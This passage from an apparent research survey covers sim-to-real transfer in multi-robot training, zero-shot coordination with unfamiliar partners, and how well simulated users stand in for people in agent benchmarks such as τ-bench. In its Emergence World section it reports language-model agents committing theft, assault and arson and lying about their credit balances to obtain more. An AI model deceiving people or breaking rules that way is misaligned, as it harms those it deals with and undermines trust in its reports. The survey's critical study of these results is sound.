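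The researchers used two simulators. The first, based on the physics program pyBullet, is fast. It divides the arena and the cars' movements into discrete steps, and all cars act in sync. The second, based on Gazebo, has continuous movement and lets cars finish their movements at different times, as on hardware. It is too slow for training, so the researchers trained policies in pyBullet and used Gazebo as a stand-in for the real arena.

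Their fix works as follows:

1. Train the policies in pyBullet.
2. Run them in Gazebo and record what happens, including states that never arise when all cars act in step.
3. Divide three of these recordings into five segments each, and take the first state of every segment.
4. Train again in pyBullet, starting from these states.

Another method replaced 30% of actions with a stop during training, a form of domain randomisation meant to imitate failed actions. Each method produced three trained models, and each model played 10 episodes of each task in Gazebo. For the competition, "success" means that either team finished its structure.

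| Training | Letters, pyBullet | Letters, Gazebo | Competition, pyBullet | Competition, Gazebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97% | 47% | 73% | 43% |
| Random stops | 90% | 50% | 73% | 47% |
| Recorded starting states | 98% | 67% | 76% | 53% |
| Both | 99% | 77% | 72% | 67% |

Every number in the table comes from a simulator. For simplicity, the paper uses "sim-to-real gap" to mean the difference between pyBullet and Gazebo. The abstract's claim that the new method improves "Sim2Real performance by 20%" matches the rise from 47% to 67% on the letters task in Gazebo.

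The paper gives no success rates for the physical cars. It reports that success was relatively low when the researchers first deployed the policies directly, and it describes what the cars did afterwards. For example, in both simulators and in the real arena, a car drove into the other team's area and raised a block to obstruct it. So the learned strategies can appear on hardware, but the paper does not measure how often they work there.

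Even between simulators, the gain from recorded starting states alone is uncertain. Successes rose from 14 to 20 out of 30, and if the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The evidence for both changes together is stronger, with 23 successes instead of 14. The extra starting states also came from Gazebo, the simulator used for the test, so they will help on hardware only to the extent that Gazebo's timing errors resemble the real ones. However, the method also allows researchers to record the states on real robots.

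The retraining teaches a team to recover from the states that asynchrony produces, but not to expect delays, because all cars still act in step during the second round of training. Recovery also depends on what a robot can observe. The craft robots receive the other cars' positions, so they can tell when something has gone wrong. In the curtain example, A would learn from this retraining that square 4 is sometimes occupied, but it still could not tell when.

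### Faster commands on factory robots

Abdalwhab and colleagues show how timing can lead a developer to choose the wrong setting. Their two robots collect finished parts from two machines and carry them to a storage area. The researchers switched off the robots' arms and used boxes in place of the machines, so a part counted as collected or delivered when a robot reached the right place. They trained the policy in a detailed simulator without sensor noise, where it issued a new command 20 times a second. In simulation, the robots delivered an average of 3.34 out of a possible four parts per 15-second episode.

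They then changed how often the policy issued commands. In simulation, they added sensor noise and ran each rate 10 times in each of two layouts. In the harder layout, raising the rate from 10 to 120 commands a second increased average deliveries per run from 8.0 to 9.9 and reduced collisions from 0.4 to zero. A developer who had only these results would choose 120 commands a second.

On the physical robots, 120 commands a second was a poor choice. The researchers did seven one-minute hardware runs, one at each of 20, 40, 60 and 120 commands a second in the easier layout and one at each of the three lower rates in the harder layout. In the easier layout, the robots moved more parts at 40 than at 20, but fewer at higher rates. At 120, a robot also brushed against a box, the only contact in any run. In the harder layout, performance fell slightly as the rate rose. The researchers counted parts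 and measured distances instead of reporting a success rate.

Delays in communication, position estimates and motor control, which the simulator left out or idealised, are a more likely cause of the difference than the laser scanners' limit of 34 scans a second. The scan limit has been suggested as the cause because the policy acts repeatedly on the same observation when commands outpace the scanners. But the simulated scanners had the same limit, and faster commands still helped in simulation.

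The evidence that any particular rate is best is weak, because each setting had only one real run per layout. The statistical analysis splits six of the runs into 63 trips between machines and storage. Trips in the same run share that run's start and accumulated position errors, so they provide less evidence than 63 separate runs would.

### Miniature cars in Duckietown

In the earlier driving experiment, Candela and colleagues used Duckietown, a model town for small robot cars. Three cars had to drive round a track as fast as possible without leaving it, hitting each other or hitting three parked cars. The researchers list asynchrony among the causes of the gap, since the simulator moves the cars one after another on its own clock, while real cars may act at any time.

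The study compared three policies, trained with no, medium or high randomisation of steering and motor settings, with a hand-written set of driving rules. Each of the four drove 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real track, for 400 steps per run. The study measured performance by average reward rather than success rate. The reward combined speed with penalties for collisions, leaving the track and changing lanes.

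The policy trained without randomisation scored best in simulation but worst of the three learned policies on the track. The policy trained with medium randomisation did best on the track, while the one trained with high randomisation drove too cautiously. The learned policies almost never collided in simulation but did collide in reality.

On the real track, the policies trained with randomisation earned on average 1.85 times the reward of the hand-written rules. Duckietown's project page, *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving*, has a different abstract, which claims that randomisation can reduce the gap by 90%. That figure is harder to interpret because randomisation also slightly lowered the simulated score, which by itself narrows the gap.

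The experiment shows that policies can learn to tolerate differences between motors. It provides little evidence about asynchrony, because none of the randomised settings concerned timing. The researchers blame the gap mainly on the cars' unreliability.

### How exact should the simulator be?

Candela and colleagues conclude that randomisation cannot close the gap completely without a more accurate simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe ways to build one. Some engineers measure a robot's physical properties and delays and copy them into the simulator, while others train a neural network on recordings of real motion to correct the simulator's errors.

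Hanna had earlier worked on a method for correcting simulators with real data, but Labiosa and Hanna trained football policies in a highly simplified simulator instead. It represents robots as rectangles and the ball as a circle, and the robots move exactly as commanded, without legs, balance or momentum. It runs 30 times as fast as a detailed simulator built by B-Human, a champion team in the RoboCup robot football competition. On the physical robots, B-Human's existing software handles vision, position and walking, and the learned policy decides only where to go and when to kick.

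At first the policies failed to learn even simple useful behaviour. The researchers then matched the simulated robots' speed to that of the real ones. They made several other features less realistic, with robots about four times their true size, a goal half its true size, and instantaneous kicks, although a real kick takes about a second. They also added random noise to the ball's motion when a robot pushes it.

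To find out which changes mattered, they trained further policies with one change undone at a time. Two robots played from six starting positions, three with an empty field and three with a stationary defender. Each policy had 10 trials per position on hardware and 100 in B-Human's detailed simulator. These are the average success rates for the four policies that the researchers tested in both:

| Training simulator | Physical robots | Detailed simulator |
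|---|---|---|
| All changes | 83% | 88% |
| Walking speed too high | 62% | 61% |
| Robots at their true size | 52% | 58% |
| No noise when pushing the ball | 28% | 49% |

The noise mattered most. Without it, pushing the ball was perfectly reliable in the simple simulator, so the robots learned to push the ball towards the goal and hardly ever kicked. A real ball rolls off unpredictably when a robot walks into it. With the noise, the robots learned to kick, which the real robots do precisely. The simulator still modelled the contact between foot and ball incorrectly, but the robots no longer learned a strategy that depended on that error.

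Oversized robots probably helped because they taught the policies to keep their distance from other robots. But making simulated kicks take as long as real ones reduced success in the detailed simulator from 88% to 57%, because the robots again learned to push the ball. Copying a real delay into the training simulator can therefore make a team worse. This may be less true for tasks where robots must pass each other at a precise moment, which this task did not require.

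The training simulation still needed some realism. Training with robots that walked too slowly was even more harmful than training with robots that walked too fast, and led to an average success rate of 32% in the detailed simulator. Adding noise did not always help either, and random errors in the robots' observations reduced success in that simulator to 52%. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that B-Human's position estimates were already good enough, so the added errors only made it harder to learn where the ball was.

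The detailed simulator was also useful for testing, since the four policies ranked in the same order there as on the physical robots. It was less reliable for individual positions. From one position with a defender, the policy trained without ball noise scored 89% in the detailed simulator and 30% on the physical robots.

These results count against the idea that every increase in realism improves transfer. They do not show that simple simulators are better than detailed ones, because Labiosa and Hanna did not train the same policies in B-Human's simulator and test them on the robots. They compared their policy with B-Human's hand-tuned behaviour only in simulation, where the success rates were similar (88% and 91%) and B-Human's robots scored sooner from all six positions. A direct test would give both simulators the same computing time, since the simple one can provide 30 times as much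 experience in that time.

The result also depends on B-Human's software for seeing and walking. The simple simulator could leave out legs and balance because this software already handled them on the real robot. *IDEA* similarly relies on its controller to make each real step match the simulated one. Without such software, the robots would have to learn the physical skills as well, and the simulator would need to model them.

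## Why do agents that work well together fail with unfamiliar partners?

A team can fail after a change of partner even if its sensors, motors and clocks all match the simulator. The usual cause is that the new partner doesn't follow the team's conventions, which are ways of acting that work only because the partners share them. Driving on the left is a convention, since driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did it. The tone that robot B sounds at the blind corner is also a convention.

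Agents that train together develop conventions by adapting to each other. In self-play, the standard method, agents train with the same partners they will have in the test. At first they act almost at random. If B happens to sound its tone slightly more often when it approaches the corner, A gets slightly more reward by waiting after a tone. B then gets more reward for sounding it, and the habit grows until both policies depend on it. In another training run, A might by chance learn to go ahead after a tone instead. Both teams would get the same self-play score, but a robot from one team would misread a robot from the other.

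In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents on a game in which each had to predict what the others would do next. The agents settled into simple synchronised routines, largely ignored their observations, and scored 9.97. When the researchers replaced two of the agents with programs that followed fixed rules, the score fell to 4.80. But networks with memory did learn to predict such programs when trained with them from the start, so the failure came from the choice of training partners rather than a limit of the networks.

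### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates the problem with a very small game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and have a reward of 1, while the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

Suppose two agents score only if they choose the same lever out of ten, where nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine and score 1. They settle on that lever by chance, so two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They could reliably score 0.9 by both choosing the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that either can tell apart from the rest.

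Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each player picks one of the nine at random with probability p, and the tenth lever otherwise, the expected score is

p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)²

This value is highest at p = 0, where it equals 0.9. But self-play steers agents away from that choice, because any pair that trains together can get a higher reward by switching to a lever worth 1. A developer who picks the agents with the best self-play scores will therefore discard the only policy that works reliably with unfamiliar partners.

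Self-play has produced champion programs for Go and poker. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why such successes don't carry over to teamwork. In a two-player contest where one side's loss is the other's gain, an agent can plan for the opponent's best reply, and no other reply can leave it worse off. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1 because its plan relied on the partner doing its part.

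### How small differences in a partner add up

As in the corridor, a partner that behaves differently in deployment affects an agent in the same way as an error in the simulator's transitions. Carroll and colleagues use this idea in training by building a model of a human player into the game and treating its choices as part of the dynamics.

We can calculate the possible loss in performance. Suppose that A's policy is fixed and that, in every state, B's real and simulated action probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so ε = 0.01 means that the real B departs from the simulated B at most about once in 100 steps. The state includes both agents' memories, and the physics is the same in simulation and reality, so the probabilities of the next state also differ by at most ε.

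Let each reward lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state, and let each later step count for γ times as much as the one before. The total reward from any state then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Write Δ for the largest difference, over all states, between the expected total reward in simulation and in deployment. Two things contribute to it:

- The next state may be a different one. This changes the expected future reward by at most ε/(1 − γ).
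- Even from the same next state, the totals can differ by up to Δ, because the partner can deviate again later.

Both effects begin one step ahead, so they count for γ times as much:

Δ ≤ γ[ε/(1 − γ) + Δ], which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95, the maximum return is 20. An ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 3.8. If A has four partners and each is off by 0.01, their joint behaviour can be off by up to 0.04, which raises the bound to 15.2.

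This is a worst case. It assumes that a single deviation can take the team from earning 1 on every step to earning nothing from then on, as a crash might. It also counts deviations that happen after the team has failed. Counting only the first deviation in each run lowers the two figures to about 3.2 and 8.6. If the team always recovered within five steps, it would lose at most about 1 point out of 20 with a single partner at ε = 0.01.

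When the mismatch ε is above about 0.053, the bound exceeds the maximum return and so gives no information. In the corridor example, the simulated B gave way 95% of the time and the real one 60%, a difference of 0.35. Developers have to test an agent with partners that unfamiliar to find out how it will do with them.

### Cross-play tables

A cross-play test pairs agents from separate training runs. Researchers put the results in a table with one row for each agent in the first role and one column for each agent in the second. The diagonal holds self-play scores, and the other cells hold cross-play scores.

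*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses Cat & Dog, a game from earlier research, to show what such a table can reveal. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without affecting the score, remove the wall and lose the team 5 points, or end the game and earn it 1 point. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

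Consider three policies. One uses "on" for cat, one uses "on" for dog, and a cautious one removes the wall as Alice and refuses to guess from a light as Bob. The rules give these joint scores:

| Alice's policy | Bob: on = cat | Bob: on = dog | Bob: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| On = cat | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| On = dog | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The policies average 8.3 in self-play and −1.5 in cross-play. The cautious policy has the lowest self-play score, but it earns 5 with every partner when it plays Alice. Signalling with the light is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will interpret the signal as she intends.

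The best-known result of this kind comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method called SAD, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

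The 12 agents all came from one training method, so even a high cross-play score among them would not show how well they work with other kinds of partners. *Melting Pot*, a test suite introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), addressed this by withholding the test partners during training. Its games have between two and sixteen players and include conflicts of interest as well as teamwork. Developers may train their agents however they like on the "substrate", the physical part of a game, such as its map and rules. For the test, the researchers add a "background population" of unfamiliar agents. This separates failures caused by new partners from failures caused by new surroundings, but the result still depends on which agents are in the background population.

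### People as partners

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitated human play, then trained an agent to work with that model. They used the other half to build a second imitation, the "proxy human", for testing.

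The agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy human. So did agents from population-based training, where a group of agents trains together and copies of the best members replace the worst. The agent that had trained with the human model did far better with the proxy human. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone circling in the same direction and kept colliding with a partner who went the other way.

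The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than it had been with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned an agent's habits during the game and worked around them, which the proxy could not do. A simulated partner can therefore exaggerate a failure as well as hide one, and simulated customers may do the same.

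Giving each person only one type of agent keeps the games independent, but differences between people then add noise. Having everyone play with every agent allows comparisons within the same person. In *CooT* (2025), for example, participants play with seven agents in each of three kitchens, after a warm-up. However, people improve over 21 games, so the order in which they meet the agents has to vary.

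### Training for strangers

Hu and colleagues' remedy, called other-play, removes the information on which agents base arbitrary choices. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping all the reds and blues is one. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected return of two policies trained together. Other-play maximises

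E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling of the partner's policy. In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that picks one of them now meets a partner on the same lever only one time in nine, so it learns to choose the lever that pays 0.9. In Hanabi, a code such as "red means play your newest card" stops working because the partner sees the colours in a different arrangement.

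Other-play raised the average cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Even without other-play, training the agents to predict whether each card was playable as a side task raised the cross-play score to 17.65. Using both changes raised it to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. In games with the same deck, the other-play agent scored higher than the self-play agent 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. Cross-play among programs can be a poor guide to play with people. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, more than twice its score with human partners.

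The theoretical case for other-play assumes that the partner uses it too. Hu and colleagues argue that no other pair of learning rules would then do better, but *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes their proof as informal and defines the problem more strictly. Some conventions also stay the same under any relabelling. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, but a stranger would still misunderstand it.

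A second remedy is to train an agent with a varied population of partners, so that it has to respond to what each partner does and cannot rely on one partner's habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to score significantly above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). If the researchers compared all four agents with that average, the chance that at least one would reach that p-value by luck is roughly one in six. The players did follow several different conventions, which supports the idea behind the method.

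The main objection to this remedy is that a generated population may leave out the partners that an agent will meet. In the lever game, a developer could train many pairs by self-play and collect partners that use all nine of the equal levers. None of them would ever pick the tenth lever, which pays 0.9, even though the population looks as varied as possible. An agent trained with this population will choose one of the nine, score 0.11 on average with partners from the population, and score nothing with anyone who sensibly picks the tenth. Hu and colleagues found that training a population also failed to produce good cross-play in Hanabi, and said the lever game made this unsurprising in hindsight.

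People can also want things that the reward leaves out. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person tries to make tomato soup, perhaps because they dislike onions. An agent trained with a generated population of partners adds onions anyway and spoils the order, because every partner it trained with played only for points. The paper proposes assuming during training that humans have such biases, but a developer still has to guess which ones.

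### Language models as partners

Language models might avoid some of these problems because they can use the meanings of words. The nine equal levers have no labels, but real objects do, and two strangers may both pick the object that stands out. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games where the agents could not talk to each other. Some agents chose each action themselves, while others wrote a program that fixed the policy for both players in advance.

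Labels helped in some games and hurt in others. In a card-guessing game with hints, the agents that chose their own actions matched people's results. In a variant of the lever game, one lever gives a reward of 1.01 and another carries a big red arrow. Two players can coordinate if both choose the lever with the higher reward or both choose the one with the arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

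In Cat & Dog, most pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall would guarantee. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its written reasoning that the meaning of the light was arbitrary, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the natural convention was "on" for dog. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

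Whether better models will fix this is disputed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation and outside researchers, says it is reasonable to expect coordination failures to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Hayler and colleagues' results are mixed. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the cautious policy in Cat & Dog, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when allowed more reasoning, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. These results are compatible with the report's expectation if better communication is what reduces failures, since the games forbid communication.

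As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that all developers add the same short set of written principles to their agents' instructions. Under these principles, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Agents given the principles consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. Among agents that chose their own actions, the principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They did little for agents that wrote programs, and they made agents too cautious in games where the agents could have built a convention during play. The method assumes that developers agree on the principles, but it can help even if they don't, because an agent that removes the wall as Alice earns 5 points however Bob would have read the light. The experiments paired models only with other models, so they don't show whether the principles would help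 with human partners.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report includa driving experiment with two language models that had learned conflicting conventions. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A vision model described each traffic scene to both. Together, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies of GPT-3.5 without this training.

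The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the case study reports no result for two cars trained on the same country's rules, so some of the failures could come from the extra training itself rather than the conflicting conventions. The researchers also deliberately created the conflict, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't measure how often real vehicles' conventions would conflict.

### Agents in mixed company

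The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the study, warned that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, tested agents together in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The study put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had to earn energy to survive, could vote on laws, and had rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

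The company's headline finding is that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the rules among copies of themselves but broke them in the mixed town. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's web account, suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The paper gives these rates of assault, theft and arson as a share of all actions:

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
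|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |

The figure for Claude in the mixed town comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents there. If exactly one of the 12 Claude agents across the two towns would have broken the rules in either town, there was a one in six chance that it would be in the mixed town. Grok's figure changed the most, in the opposite direction, but that comparison is also uneven because all the agents in the Grok town died within four days.

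The Claude agents also broke rules among themselves. The researchers checked the agents' statements against their credit records and confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits said it had none left and asked others for one. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent. Judged by lying rather than by theft and violence, the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town, although two agents provide little evidence either way.

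Akkil and colleagues state that they ran each town "several times" and that the overall pattern was consistent, but they do not give the number of runs. The published figures come from one run per town, and the paper makes no causal claims from them. The company's web account reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in its paper adds up to 237. The company also has an interest in the conclusion. Verdict, a business news site, quotes its chief executive arguing that model-level safeguards cannot keep such systems predictable and that the systems need a separate layer of formal verification.

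Even with many runs, comparing these five towns could not show that agents pick up norms from one another. The mixed town had more theft than the Claude town, and seven of its ten agents died, so a Claude agent there faced different circumstances as well as different neighbours. To separate these effects, the researchers could keep the neighbours' models the same, block their thefts and attacks, and see whether the Claude agents still broke the rules.

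## How well do simulated users stand in for real people?

A user simulator is a language model prompted or trained to play the human in a test conversation. Developers of customer-service agents rely on simulators because recruiting people is slow and expensive, while a program can hold thousands of conversations overnight. If simulated customers talk or make decisions differently from real ones, the agent's score may not reflect how well it would perform with real customers.

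### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that many developers now use, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, an agent serves a simulated customer, and neither can directly see the database of orders or bookings. The agent has tools to read or change the database and must follow a written policy. The customer, played by GPT-4 in the original version, has an instruction, hidden from the agent, that sets out who they are and what they want. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so each side has information that the other lacks.

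In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent learns this only from her messages. When she ends the conversation, a program checks that the database shows the one correct outcome, the return of the bottle, and that the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues note that the check can miss a policy violation. An agent that issued the return without asking Davis to confirm it would break the policy and still score 1.

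The same task can go differently each time because the agent's and the simulated user's messages vary. Yao and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in a single attempt about 61% of the time and in all eight attempts about 25% of the time. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, with telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools, as in technical support.

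### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University replaced the simulator with 451 people recruited online, using all 165 tasks. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and rated it in a survey. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

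Three separate batches of participants each covered every task, producing 495 human conversations. The researchers could therefore score one group of people against another. That score serves as an upper limit for simulators, since a simulator can hardly be expected to resemble one group of people more closely than another group does.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100:

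- **Communication style** covers features such as politeness and message length.
- **Information pattern** covers how much detail the customer gives and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions and expressions of certainty or doubt.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- **Outcome calibration** compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers.
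- **Evaluation** compares the survey ratings that simulators and people give.

The first four scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people,

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the coefficient is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a coefficient of about 7. Each of the four scores averages several such coefficients. Small differences in rare behaviour can lower the coefficient sharply. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a simulator never does, the coefficient is zero, although the two differ in less than 1% of messages.

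For outcome calibration, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total, and the two p values are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The evaluation score is 100 × (1 − the average absolute difference in ratings), with all ratings rescaled from 0 to 1.

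The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on average, while people scored 92.7 when measured against other people. The widest gap was in style, where the simulator scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. The simulator's other scores were 86.6 for information, 74.5 for clarification, 87.6 for error reaction, 88.1 for calibration and 74.3 for evaluation.

A simulated user can have a low index without producing misleading success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between batches of people. GPT-5.1 scored higher, at 73.5, but had a larger calibration error of 0.172. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds should therefore check the calibration error separately.

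### Customers who tell the agent everything

People tended to give information a little at a time. One participant was returning an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The participant wrote just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the request in full sentences, saying that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

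*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in planning tasks. The study compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones. In travel, recipe and study planning, but not in choosing gifts, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people more often worked step by step.

In Dec-POMDP terms, the customer's goal is a part of the state that the agent cannot observe, and each message is an observation that reveals some of it. A simulator that gives complete details at the start removes the uncertainty that the agent was meant to resolve. The test then still measures whether the agent uses its tools correctly and follows the policy, but no longer whether it notices missing information and asks for it.

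If simulated users give complete details more often than real users do, the worse agent can look better in simulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one agent acts immediately and succeeds 90% of the time when the opening message is complete, but 50% of the time when it is not. A second agent always checks first and succeeds 75% of the time either way. If 80% of simulated users give complete details, the first agent succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and looks better. If only 30% of real users do, it succeeds 62% of the time with them and is worse than the second agent.

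In the Carnegie Mellon study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, at rates up to 77.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to the simulators' cooperative behaviour, including early disclosure and patience with the agent's mistakes. But the simulators differed from people in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers could keep the same simulator and goals and vary only when the simulated user reveals the details.

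### Ratings and model capability

Simulated users can also rate agents more favorably than people do. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people for the agent's human-likeness (by 1.11 points on a three-point scale) and for willingness to use the agent again (by 0.83 points on a five-point scale). It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The automatic check often disagreed with people too. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, and the check may reject a reasonable solution that its author didn't foresee.

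More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The GPT series was the exception, and its scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But most of that rise came early, and the small GPT-4o-mini (72.1) scored about the same as GPT-5 (72.4).

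### Reproducing the variety of users

The Dice coefficient compares averages. If half of all customers are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always in between can get a perfect score. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare the whole range of behaviour instead. They started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants, and took 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. Their method works as follows:

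1. A language model extracts the user's goal from each real conversation. The simulator receives that goal and holds its own conversation with an assistant.
2. A language model describes the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how the user makes requests, gives background and responds to answers.
3. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts these into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
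4. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each group, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q.

One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M = (P + Q)/2,

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over the groups, and the result is zero if P and Q are identical. It rises when a simulator misses behaviour that real users show or produces behaviour that they rarely show.

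Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, roughly what sampling error alone would produce. The closest of the 24 simulators on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, and its training data overlapped with the test conversations. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce the terse, commanding users in the real data and generated enthusiastic users, who offered greetings and thanks, that the real data did not contain.

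To check that the groups were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same group. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. All the simulated users talked to a Qwen3.5 model, while WildChat's users had talked to ChatGPT. People might also have behaved differently with Qwen3.5, so part of the difference may come from the assistant rather than the simulators.

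### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

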